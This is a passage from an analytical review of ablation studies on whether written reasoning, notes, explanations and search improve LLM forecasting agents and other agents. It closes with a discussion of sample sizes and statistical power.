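A bigger limitation is that OpenForesight questions require little reasoning. One asks where Club Brugge will play its home leg, and a model either knows the club's stadium or doesn't. Another asks which court will hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence, and a model familiar with British terror cases could name Westminster Magistrates' Court without much thought. The 8B model was right on 86–94% of questions when the news passages contained the answer and on 26–33% when they did not. Because the dataset excludes numerical answers, it also excludes base-rate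 arithmetic, where written steps should be most useful. The results are good evidence of how reasoning affects short factual answers, but much weaker evidence of how it affects probability estimates, such as the chance of an interest-rate cut.

### Choosing which questions to reason about

Even if reasoning adds little on average, it could add more on some questions than on others. Sarfati and colleagues tried to identify those questions in advance. They had the model produce its eight most probable forced answers and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. They then measured how widely the probability was spread, using entropy:

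*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Entropy is 0 if one answer has all the probability, 0.69 if two answers have half each, and 2.08 if all eight are equally likely. The researchers sorted the 302 test questions by entropy and split them into thirds.

| Spread of candidate answers | Accuracy of forced answers | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

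Spread is a good guide to whether the model will be right but, on these figures, a poor guide to whether reasoning will help. Sarfati and colleagues describe reasoning as useful only in the middle group, but the gain in the high group is just as large in percentage points. Each group has about 100 questions, so a four-point gain is about four questions. The three gains average 3.3 points, but the paper reports 1.9 points elsewhere for the same questions, so the two analyses probably scored the answers differently.

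A forced answer costs 50 to 70 times less than a reasoned one, so Sarfati and colleagues trained a simple classifier to decide from the forced pass whether the model should reason or answer straight away. Its inputs were the entropy, the probability of the top answer, the gap between the top two, and the number of distinct answers. The classifier cut the number of tokens the model generated by 30–47% and kept accuracy within about one point of that of full reasoning.

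One point is more than half of the 1.9 points that reasoning added, and skipping reasoning on a random 40% of questions should lose only about 0.8 points (0.4 × 1.9). In the researchers' comparison, however, the classifier did better than both random skipping and a rule based on the model's stated confidence. Even so, the saving is possible largely because reasoning adds little on this dataset, and skipping it might lose more points on questions that need calculation.

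The prompt contained the answer for 5% of high-spread questions and 16% of low-spread questions. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that an agent should respond to a wide spread by searching for more evidence instead of thinking for longer, but they did not test this.

### Does longer thinking lead to overconfidence?

Developers now let users set how long a model reasons, so researchers can vary the amount of reasoning as well as remove it. Two experiments did this with search agents that forecast real events. In *FutureSim* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored very poorly with no reasoning and improved with more until the gains levelled off. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), a search agent running GPT-5.4 became markedly less accurate at low reasoning effort. An agent that reasons less may also search less well, so these results don't isolate the effect of reasoning on the forecast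 itself.

Their direction still conflicts with the forced-answer experiment, where stated confidence barely changed. Training may explain some of the difference. Eternis built its model for forecasting, and the prompt states how the score depends on the stated probability. A general-purpose model may need to work out a sensible probability in writing. *FutureSim* reports that models spent many tokens deciding what probability to give.

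Other studies have found that longer thinking makes models overconfident, but they did not use forecasting questions. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The reports label these statements with the scientists' confidence in them (low, medium, high or very high). The model had to guess the hidden label, with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

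The model guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly with no thinking and 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens. Accuracy then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and recovered to 41.7% at the maximum budget. With 300 statements, the standard error of each figure is almost three points, so the early rise could be chance, though the later fall is less likely to be. On a second set of labels, which rate the evidence that various substances cause cancer, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as thinking was enabled.

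Thinking also pushed the model's guesses further above the true labels. Lacombe and colleagues converted the labels to numbers and found that the guesses on the climate statements were too high by 6% with no thinking and by 21.3% at 384 tokens. They call this overconfidence, but it differs from overconfidence in a forecast because the model was overestimating how sure the scientists were. It did not state how sure it was of its own guesses, so the experiment can't show whether it is well calibrated.

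Access to a search engine raised the same model's accuracy from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that finding information matters more than thinking for longer. That may well be true of forecasting too, but this comparison favors search. The statements come from published reports in which the label appears right after each statement, so a search could find the answer itself.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for numerical estimates and found no overall trend in error with reasoning effort (the correlation across the thinking models was −0.013). The choice of model mattered far more, with typical errors of 16–23% for the strongest models and over 78% for some small ones. Token limits made low effort look better than it was, because models that ran out of tokens while thinking tended to answer only the easier questions. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner used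 up its 2,000 tokens on thinking and gave no valid answer 88.8% of the time.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that long reasoning might cause overconfidence because the first few sentences commit the model to a hypothesis. The model writes each later sentence to fit the earlier ones, so the argument becomes more convincing without becoming more likely to be right. Their own data don't support this. They gave the small model Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions, again not forecasts, and its calibration improved, with error falling from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also state that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every reasoning budget. These results can't both be right, because calibration error is an average of absolute gaps and can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy.

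### Does the starting belief predict the update?

A better test of this idea tracks the model's belief as it reasons. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) starts from a rule of rational belief. A forecaster who says 80% but expects to reach 86% after thinking it over should say 86% now. A rational forecaster's current estimate already includes every revision that could be expected, so it can't be used to predict whether the next revision will be up or down. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

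The Martingale Score measures how far a model departs from the rule. The researchers take its belief before and after reasoning on many questions and fit a straight line:

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant + error

The slope *M* is the score. Suppose a model answers four questions:

| Question | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 14% | −6 points |
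| B | 40% | 38% | −2 points |
| C | 60% | 62% | +2 points |
| D | 80% | 86% | +6 points |

The slope is 0.2 because the change in belief rises by 2 points for every 10-point increase in starting belief. The model's beliefs moved further in the direction they already leaned. He et al. call a positive slope belief entrenchment. If the changes had been −6, +6, +6 and −6, the slope would have been 0, since a high starting belief would be no more likely to rise than a low one. A negative slope would mean that beliefs tend to move back towards the middle.

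The study by He and colleagues used real forecasting questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, unlike the thinking-budget studies by Lacombe and colleagues and by Hiremath and Hiremath. It also covered contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and decisions on whether to accept papers at a machine-learning conference. The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with no system prompt, with one that encouraged critical thinking, and with one that told the model to stick to its initial view.

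With chain of thought, the score was positive for 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type, including all 18 for forecasting. Fifteen of the forecasting scores were statistically significant. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the conference papers and 0.103 for the contested opinions. When He and colleagues had models debate copies of themselves, 12 of the 18 forecasting scores were negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

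A score of 0.037 is small, but it applies to each step of reasoning. If one forecast starts at 20% and another at 80%, the next revision should widen the gap between them by about two points. If the same slope held for ten steps, the 60-point gap would grow to about 86 points.

The beliefs in this study are GPT-4o's estimates of how strongly the reasoning favoured one outcome at each step, not probabilities that the models stated. These estimates correlated with those of two human readers at 0.88 and 0.72. Random errors in the estimates probably don't account for the positive scores, because when GPT-4o rates a starting belief too high, the next change tends to look like a fall, which pushes the slope below zero. The true scores may therefore be somewhat higher than the measured ones.

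Good reasoning can also produce a positive score. The rule applies to a forecaster whose starting belief is well calibrated, but language models tend to start too close to 50%. If events that a model rates at 60% happen 69% of the time, reasoning that moves the forecast from 60% to 69% improves it, yet the Martingale Score counts the move as entrenchment. Schoenegger and colleagues' results hint at this, since chain of thought moved forecasts away from 50% and, if anything, improved them slightly.

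He and colleagues respond that, across their forecasting combinations, Martingale Scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores. They estimate that a combination with a Martingale Score of 0 would do slightly better than always answering 50%, and one with a score of 0.04 would do worse. They take this to mean that entrenchment harms accuracy, and the correlation remained when they controlled for model and prompt. But something else about a combination could still produce both a high score and poor forecasts. The forecasts were also close to worthless, since the models couldn't look anything up. Moving away from 50% is more likely to hurt a forecaster who knows almost nothing about the question than one who has read the news.

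The forced-answer experiment partly supports He and colleagues' reading. Even though the model had news articles, reasoning made its leading answer more probable on two-thirds of questions and corrected few of its mistakes. But the two results concern different kinds of model. Of the six models He and colleagues tested, only DeepSeek R1 had long training in reasoning, and they say they have not studied such models systematically. They also did not give the models new evidence partway through, as a search agent would receive, so their scores measure how a model revises a belief by thinking alone.

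## Experiments that remove written reasoning from whole forecasting systems

A forecasting system contains several kinds of written reasoning, and an ablation usually removes only one of them. Researchers might delete the explanation that one model passes to another, or the notes that an agent keeps between searches, while the models still think before they answer. Such an ablation measures how much one piece of text adds to a system that still reasons elsewhere. The forced-answer experiment instead gave a single model an empty thinking block, which lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points.

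### Hiding one model's explanation from another

Suppose a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. At least one forecast is wrong, because every win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. Setting both to 45% makes them consistent, but if the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this makes the correct first forecast wrong. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a second model to fix such conflicts by reading the forecasts' explanations.

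For each ForecastBench question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions about the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and stricter or looser versions of the same event. GPT-5.1 then searched the web and forecast each question separately. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, read the whole cluster of about seven questions and revised the probability for each. Its training rewarded forecasts that were accurate, consistent and close to the originals.

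For the ablation, the researchers removed GPT-5.1's explanations and kept the questions and probabilities. They retrained the second model without the explanations so that it could learn to use only the remaining inputs.

| | Brier score | Improvement | Typical error in the sum of an event and its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1's original forecasts | 0.1517 | | 22 points |
| Revised with explanations | 0.1375 | 9.32% | 7 points |
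| Revised without explanations | 0.1476 | 2.67% | 8 points |

The last column is the root mean squared error of the sum of the two probabilities, which should be 100%. The other measures of consistency also improved almost as much without the explanations as with them. A model can make forecasts consistent from the numbers alone, but it needs the text to identify which forecast to change. Without the text, it was no more accurate than a formula that makes the smallest changes needed for consistency, which improved the Brier score by 2.79%. The accuracy gap between the two versions of the second model is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002, on 1,587 questions).

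This is good evidence that the text is useful, but weaker evidence that the reasoning in it is. The second model gets the facts that GPT-5.1 found online only through this text. If GPT-5.1 found a new poll, deleting its explanation also deletes the poll. Separating the effect of the reasoning from that of the facts would require giving the second model a list of the facts without any argument, which Yuan and colleagues did not try.

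The experiment also didn't remove any reasoning that either model did before its own forecast. The deleted text was a rationale. The instructions asked GPT-5.1 for a probability, a brief explanation, up to five reasons on each side and up to five uncertainties, and its forecasts were the same in both conditions. The second model ran with its thinking switched off, and the researchers calculated its forecast from how likely it was to write "yes" rather than "no".

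The instructions listed the probability before the explanation. If GPT-5.1 answered in that order, the explanation came too late to affect its probability. The explanation could still have improved the system's final forecast, because another model read it.

### Taking away an agent's running notes

Murphy's ablation removed the belief state, the running summary that the agent rewrites at every step. The agent without it kept its tools and its full history of searches and results, and still reasoned before each action. Both versions averaged five runs on each question. The table shows how much the belief state changed the Brier Index (higher is better), with 95% intervals for the overall change.

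| Model | Overall score without it | Overall change | Market questions | Data questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 (1.95 to 4.25) | +5.34 | +0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 (1.12 to 3.02) | +4.06 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 (−0.86 to 0.00) | −0.62 | −0.22 |

Nearly all the gain came from market questions, where the prompt included the current market price. Repeating that price would have scored 81.5 on these questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.2 with the belief state and 78.9 without it, which is worse than repeating the price. The belief state may therefore have helped partly by keeping the agent from moving its forecasts away from a good initial estimate.

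The spread of the forecasts fits this explanation. With the belief state, the average standard deviation across runs on the same market question fell from 0.094 to 0.030 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.105 to 0.032 for Gemini 3 Flash. It rose slightly for GPT-5.4, which did not benefit from the belief state. Murphy suggests that the notes might also lead to better search queries, but could not test this.

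Earlier runs with another model, Kimi K2.5, show how such a comparison can mislead. The belief state seemed to help Kimi a great deal, but on market questions the agent submitted a forecast in 82.4% of runs with the belief state and only 6.2% without it. A run that ended without a forecast counted as 0.5 if the agent had no belief state, but if it had one, the run could use the last probability the agent had written down. Much of the apparent gain could therefore have come from recovering failed runs, and Murphy left out the Kimi results.

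Even occasional failures to submit a forecast can worsen the Brier score on questions with lopsided odds. If four runs give 0.05 and a failed fifth counts as 0.5, the average is 0.14. When the event doesn't happen, the Brier score rises from 0.0025 to 0.0196. Submission rates therefore matter for the Gemini comparisons too.

### Can the notes replace the history?

In a separate memory test, the agent kept its notes but not its history. At each step, it saw only its instructions, the question, its latest belief state and the latest tool result. Evidence from earlier searches could therefore reach the forecast only through its notes.

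Murphy ran this test with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 100 new questions, running each version twice per question. The agent scored 75.12 with only its notes and 72.72 with its full history. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.17 to 4.36, so the notes-only agent may have been better and is unlikely to have been much worse. The scores exclude eight questions on which at least one run failed to submit a forecast. This happened in 9 of 200 runs with the full history and 1 of 200 with only the notes.

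Either the notes contained most of what the agent needed from its earlier searches, or those searches added little. Market prices make the second explanation plausible for half of the questions. A more informative test would leave out prices and use questions where the agent finds the decisive fact early.

### Replacing the model's judgment with a formula

Murphy also tested whether a formula could weigh the evidence as well as the agent did. For 80 questions, Gemini 3 Flash gave each of the agent's search results two ratings from 0 to 10, one for how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen and one for how typical it would be if the event were not. The formula added 0.5 to each rating, took the logarithm of their ratio, multiplied it by a constant and added the result to the log-odds of the forecast.

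Suppose a news report gets ratings of 8 and 4. The logarithm of 8.5/4.5 is 0.64. Multiplying this by a constant of 0.35 gives 0.22, which raises a forecast of 50% to about 56%. A constant below 1 reduces double counting when several reports repeat the same news.

The best version of the formula scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, compared with 63.1 for the starting estimates and 70.4 for the ordinary agent. The agent therefore forecast more accurately by weighing the same evidence freely, even though Murphy chose the formula's constant using the same 80 questions, which favours the formula. This supports the idea that a model's judgment adds something to retrieved facts, but it doesn't show how much of that judgment depends on written reasoning, because the model could have weighed the evidence without writing anything.

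### Merging forecasts by reading their traces

If reasoning traces contain useful information about which forecast to trust, a model that reads them should be more accurate than a plain average of the forecasts. Alur and colleagues tested this on 498 ForecastBench questions, with ten runs per question.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor that searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
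| Median of the ten forecasts | 0.1138 |
| Mean of the ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that reads the forecasts and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor that picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |

Reading alone did worse than averaging. The supervisor that had to pick a single forecast did especially badly, and 7.2% of its choices were no more accurate than the three worst forecasts for the question.

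The searching supervisor did better than the mean, but it had two advantages besides seeing the traces. It could find new evidence, and it rated its confidence in each change as high, medium or low. The system used its forecast only when that confidence was high and otherwise kept the mean. Alur and colleagues did not test a supervisor that searched without seeing the traces, so the gain may have little to do with reading them.

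The supervisor's gain over the mean was also small, at 0.0015. The paper's two scores for the same baseline, a single run without any merging, differ by more than that (0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in the other). The full system's published score, 0.1076, is the same as the score for the plain mean after Platt scaling, so it's unclear whether the supervisor contributed to it.

Murphy's version of the searching supervisor received the traces without their probabilities. It did worse than the mean in tests whose figures were not published. Hiding the probabilities may have hurt its accuracy, since a trace often doesn't show how strongly its author favored an answer. The confidence rule may also explain the conflicting results, because it protects the AIA system from many of its supervisor's mistakes.

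Training might make a model better at reading traces. GPT-5.1 improved the original forecasts by 5.83% when Yuan and colleagues gave it the same clusters and explanations as their trained model, which improved them by 9.32%. Averaging ten GPT-5.1 runs improved them by 6.57%. The trained model's lead over this average could be chance (p = 0.21), but its advantage in consistency is much clearer, so reading explanations may be worthwhile for someone who needs a set of related forecasts that agree.

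The related questions contributed little to accuracy. In another version, the second model read ten runs on the same question, with their explanations, and improved the score by 8.88%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result with related questions.

### Less thinking and simpler pipelines

Other experiments change how much an agent reasons, or how it organises its reasoning. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* compares an ordinary ReAct agent with AuditForecast, a system that makes the agent build its forecast in fixed steps. The agent first calculates a base probability, using a statistical model if one suits the question. It then lists factors that the base probability doesn't cover and gives each one a multiplier for the odds.

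One question asked whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. They stood at $296.71 beforehand, and a model of random price movements gave a 23.6% chance, or odds of 0.308. The agent multiplied the odds by 0.85 for weak stock-index futures, by 0.78 because the shares had repeatedly passed $300 during the day and fallen back, and by 1.12 for strong earnings. This gave odds of 0.229, or a probability of 19%. Three research agents that wrote ordinary prose gave 75%, 45% and 43%. Apple closed below $300.

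The researchers tested both designs with GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high reasoning effort on 90 questions from Polymarket. AuditForecast scored better at all three levels and stayed fairly stable at low effort, where the ordinary agent's accuracy dropped sharply. This may be because the fixed steps make the agent write down calculations it would otherwise do while thinking. But the number of searches also varied with effort, so missing evidence may explain part of the drop.

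In a larger test at medium effort, AuditForecast scored 0.1225 on 562 Polymarket questions, against 0.1342 for the ordinary agent. Both versions reasoned in writing, so the difference comes from how they reasoned and searched. In a smaller ablation, the model combined AuditForecast's factors in prose instead of multiplying the odds, and the Brier score rose from 0.0764 to 0.0815.

This conflicts with Murphy's finding that free judgment beats a formula, but the two formulas differ. AuditForecast's agent chooses each multiplier after looking for overlap with the other factors, while Murphy's formula uses separate typicality ratings for each search result. The AuditForecast ablation also used only 37 questions.

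In *The Power of Simplicity in LLM-Based Event Forecasting*, Zhang, Abbood and colleagues (2025) replaced a ReAct agent, which reasons step by step, with a pipeline that retrieves information and then asks the model for a forecast. The pipeline was more accurate and used 10% as many tokens. Repeated cycles of reasoning made smaller models less accurate but helped larger ones, such as those with 70 billion parameters.

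This change removed the agent's loop of thinking and acting, so it doesn't show the effect of the written thoughts alone. Structured statistics improved the forecasts, while unstructured text such as news headlines made them worse. An agent that keeps gathering text may therefore do worse because of what it reads, even if its reasoning is sound. Because the result depended on model size, it also may not apply to current systems, which use much stronger models.

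*When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) uses deterministic components, which always give the same output for the same input, in place of a language model's reasoning. Despite the paper's title, its results therefore can't show whether written reasoning helps a language model forecast.

### How much does search matter?

Removing search is a useful comparison to removing reasoning, because an agent can reason well and still lack the facts it needs. When Alur and colleagues removed search from their system but left the model free to reason, its Brier score on ForecastBench worsened from 0.1140 to 0.1230. When the system instead ran about three searches the model had planned in advance, the score was 0.1174. More than a third of the benefit of search therefore came from letting the agent choose each search after seeing earlier results.

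Search helped more on the 76 questions from prediction markets. It improved the score from 0.116 to 0.085 when the model did not see the market price, and from 0.103 to 0.075 when it did, even though a price already reflects a lot of news. The price alone scored 0.096.

The largest effect came from 64 live markets that closed by 26 August 2025, where the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. Always answering 50% would have scored better than the system did without search, so the model's confidence in its outdated knowledge hurt its forecasts. These questions resolved within days, which probably made recent news unusually important.

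*Bench to the Future 2* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with its own research and with summaries prepared by someone else. The model scored 0.131 with its own research and 0.153 with the summaries. It had evidence in both cases, but it couldn't search for more after reading the summaries. The gap of 0.022 may therefore partly reflect the value of reasoning, since an agent has to think about what it has read to choose its next search.

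The table shows the main ablations on the same scale. A positive number means removing the item made forecasts worse. The figures for Murphy's agent were converted from the Brier Index.

| Study | What was removed or replaced | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5.1's explanations | +0.010 |
| Murphy, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Belief state | +0.012 |
| Murphy, Gemini 3 Flash | Belief state | +0.007 |
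| Murphy, GPT-5.4 | Belief state | −0.002 |
| Alur and colleagues, ForecastBench | Search | +0.009 |
| Alur and colleagues, market questions without prices | Search | +0.031 |
| Alur and colleagues, live markets | Search | +0.261 |
| *Bench to the Future 2* | The agent's own research, replaced by summaries | +0.022 |

On questions about current events, search matters far more than the written reasoning that was removed. But on ForecastBench as a whole, removing search hurt performance about as much as removing the explanations or Gemini 3.1 Pro's notes. News often helps little with ForecastBench's data questions.

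The comparison also favours search, because the search ablations removed all searching while the text ablations left most of the reasoning in place. GPT-5.5's very poor score without reasoning in *FutureSim* suggests that reasoning as a whole could contribute much more to an agent than these figures show. The studies also used different models and questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

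### Why small samples can't settle a difference of 0.01

Many of these effects are close to 0.01, and detecting a difference that small takes hundreds of questions. Two systems' scores on a single question can differ by much more. Suppose one system gives 50% and another gives 60%. The second system's Brier score is better by 0.09 if the event happens and worse by 0.11 if it doesn't. Even if 60% is exactly right, the second system will do worse on 40% of such questions.

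The best way to compare two systems is to have them answer the same questions and take the difference in score on each one, because questions vary so much in difficulty. In Murphy's analysis of 12 versions of the agent, differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between versions for only 2.7%. Comparing scores question by question removes most of the variation due to difficulty, but chance in how each question turns out still affects the results.

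If the differences have a standard deviation of *s* and there are *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is *s*/√*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

*n* = 7.8 × (*s*/*d*)²

Published results suggest that *s* is often around 0.1. In one comparison on 80 questions, Murphy found a difference of 0.0057 with a 95% interval from −0.0122 to 0.0290, which implies a value of about 0.09. Alur and colleagues' comparison of their system with OpenAI's o3 implies about 0.11. With *s* = 0.1, the formula gives these limits:

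| Number of questions | Standard error | Smallest difference the study would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.016 | 0.046 |
| 90 | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| 400 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| 800 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 3,100 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

In the 37-question AuditForecast ablation, each of the four changes removed or replaced one part of the system and worsened the score by 0.004 to 0.006, about a third of the standard error. All four were compared with the same baseline on the same questions, so a baseline that scored well by chance would make every change look harmful. The 90-question test of reasoning effort could detect a large loss at low effort, but not a difference of 0.01 between medium and high effort.

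The values in the table also assume that the questions are independent. Many of AuditForecast's questions concern share prices, and a single event can move many shares at once, as when news about a ceasefire with Iran drove a broad rally on 22 April 2026. If 90 questions fall into groups of ten, and the score differences within each group have a correlation of 0.3, they provide as much information as about 24 independent questions.

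Two systems are easier to compare when their forecasts differ only slightly, as when a supervisor usually keeps the mean, because *s* is smaller. But randomness in the models also adds error, which the usual calculation leaves out. Alur and colleagues note that their significance tests account for the choice of questions but not for variation in a system's forecasts between runs. Running each version several times would show how large this error is.

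## Experiments that remove reasoning from other kinds of agent

The original ReAct paper tested an agent with and without its written reasoning, which it calls "thoughts". Yao and colleagues gave Google's PaLM-540B a few worked examples of each task, either complete or with the thoughts deleted, leaving only the actions and their results. When the agent looked things up in Wikipedia, thoughts raised accuracy only slightly, from 25.7% to 27.4% on questions that combine facts from several pages and from 58.9% to 60.9% on checking claims. They helped much more in longer tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game about finding and using household objects, the agent solved 45% of games with the best set of examples without thoughts and 71% with the best set that included them. On a simulated shopping site, thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%. Without thoughts, the agent tended to split goals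 up wrongly or lose track of what it had already done.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, doubted that ReAct's performance came from the content of the thoughts. They replaced the thoughts in the ALFWorld examples with a stock phrase that contained no information about the task. GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 36.6% of games, and two versions of GPT-3.5 changed by less than four points. But Claude Opus, the best of the four models with ordinary thoughts, fell from 56.6% to 30%. The GPT-4 and Claude percentages are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 games per model, so GPT-4's gain may be only four games.

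### A scratchpad in a puzzle-solving agent

A puzzle in the ARC-AGI-1 test shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) built a pipeline for these puzzles from DeepSeek V3.2, with built-in thinking switched off throughout. Five "explorer" agents describe the patterns they find. Five "definer" agents read the descriptions, and each writes a program to carry out the rule. The system runs the programs on the example pairs and submits up to two different answers from the best programs.

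The full pipeline solved 57.50% of 400 puzzles. When Moghe and Chin removed the definers' scratchpad tool, the pipeline solved 51.75%, a drop of 5.75 points (95% interval 2.50 to 9.00), and the cost per puzzle fell by 32%, from $0.25 to $0.17.

The system still wrote plenty of reasoning, since the explorers kept their scratchpads and the definers filled in a "reasoning" field when they submitted a program. A simpler test in the same paper started with no reasoning. A single call to the model solved 15.5% of puzzles when it had to output the grid at once and 30.0% when it could write an analysis first. Allowing that analysis raised the share of puzzles solved by 14.5 points, while adding a scratchpad to a system that already reasoned raised it by less than six. The forecasting ablations mostly resemble the second case, which may be one reason their effects are small.

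The 5.75 points may be a slight overestimate because Moghe and Chin chose the pipeline's settings using scores on the same 400 puzzles, which favours the full version. Their interval covers variation between puzzles but not between runs.

### Teams that have to coordinate

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of three agents in ALEM, a survival game where they gather resources, make tools and fight. Some tasks require several agents to act in the same turn, or one agent to finish what another started within a few turns. The game scores this coordination separately from ordinary ("base") progress, each as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows the results at the hardest setting when the researchers removed one component at a time.

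| | Gemini 3.1 Pro, coordination | Gemini 3.1 Pro, base | Gemma 4 31B, coordination | Gemma 4 31B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Reasoning reduced (Gemini) or off (Gemma) | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| No scratchpad | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| No messages between agents | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

Removing reasoning was the only change that clearly lowered all four scores. In relative terms, Gemini's coordination score fell by 45% and its base score by 25%, while both of Gemma's scores fell by about 37%. These drops are much larger than those in most of the forecasting experiments, but the scores are low and noisy. Gemini played only ten games per setting, and the 95% interval for its full coordination score runs from 13.5 to 21.5.

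Removing messages hurt coordination even more. Each agent gets a fresh prompt every turn, so it loses any plan it made while reasoning unless it also wrote the plan in its scratchpad or a message. Gemini wrote its plan in one of these places on 88.8% of the turns when it planned, and Gemma did so on 60.3%. Some of the damage from removing messages may therefore come from losing the results of reasoning.

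With thinking off, Gemma also seems to have moved some of its reasoning into its scratchpad. The average entry grew from 153 to 228 characters, and the share of entries containing words such as "next" or "then" doubled from 36.6% to 73.9%. Reasoning may therefore help Gemma more than the table suggests.

### Judging, customer service and moving through a room

Of these agents, a judge is the most like a forecaster, because it gathers evidence and then gives a verdict. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents judge whether other agents have completed their tasks. The judge could search the web, query the database or inspect the documents the other agent had worked on. The test contains 516 attempts at 155 tasks and uses the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's "success" verdicts that were right with the share of real successes it found.

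DeepSeek V3.2 scored 77.34 without thinking and 77.11 with it. Shi and colleagues describe the thinking version as worse, but the 0.23-point gap is far smaller than the variation between runs (±1.36). With thinking, the model scored higher on spreadsheet tasks (86.49 against 79.71) and lower on file-system tasks (68.83 against 72.60). The spreadsheet difference could come from a few verdicts, since there were only 38 attempts. GPT-5-mini scored 72.41 at low reasoning effort, 75.99 at medium and 73.83 at high. Access to tools made a much larger difference, adding 12.85 points to DeepSeek's score. The pattern in forecasting is similar, with search helping more than the written reasoning that researchers removed.

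Customer-service agents also showed no consistent improvement when *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) made them use a thinking tool before every step in simulated retail, airline and phone tasks. Reasoning can also stop an agent from getting the information it needs. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model with thinking on did a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, while the version without thinking used the code tool correctly. In another case, the model with thinking on concluded that an online document was unreachable and never tried a search. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such failures happen, but a forecasting agent could also skip a useful search because it reasoned that the search would fail.

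In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus as agents in a simulated home that see through a camera and choose how far to move or turn. Thinking improved the models' descriptions of what was in view and their planning of pick-and-place tasks, such as putting an object in the fridge, but it lowered their success at turning the camera to centre an object (alignment) and at moving to within a metre of an object (navigation).

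Peng and colleagues suggest that too much reasoning interferes with simple actions, but their comparison of 15 models makes this less convincing as a general rule. OpenAI's o3, which always reasons before it answers, had the highest success rate in both alignment (64%) and navigation (63%), while GPT-4o, which has no built-in thinking, scored 8% and 50%. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't refute the ablation, but a model can evidently reason at length and still move precisely.

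### Deleting old reasoning while the agent goes on thinking

A long-running agent usually rereads the reasoning from its earlier steps every time it acts. Deleting this old reasoning differs from switching reasoning off, because the agent still reasons before each new action. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) deleted DeepSeek V4 Flash's old reasoning on office, coding, security and web tasks, but kept every action, tool call and result in the history.

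Their selective method uses a smaller model to estimate how predictable the words in each paragraph of reasoning are, then deletes the most predictable 80% of paragraphs. On 80 tasks, they compared it with deleting all the reasoning and with deleting words at random.

| Past reasoning deleted | Average reward | Change in total input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.627 | |
| Selected paragraphs | 0.738 | −17% |
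| All of it | 0.718 | −64% |
| Random 5% | 0.680 | −54% |
| Random 10% | 0.676 | −61% |
| Random 20% | 0.676 | −44% |
| Random 40% | 0.676 | −51% |

The improvement from 0.627 to 0.738 mostly disappeared in the full test of 260 tasks, where selective deletion raised the average reward from 0.699 to 0.718. Selective deletion did better on 102 tasks and worse on 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.16). The whole gain came from security tasks, where the average reward rose from 0.478 to 0.707. Across the other 200 tasks, it fell from 0.765 to 0.721.

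The random deletions also cast doubt on the 80-task result. It would be strange if deleting 5% of the words helped as much as deleting 40%. The unchanged agent may have done badly on these tasks by chance, which would make any change look good. Running the unchanged agent several more times would test this.

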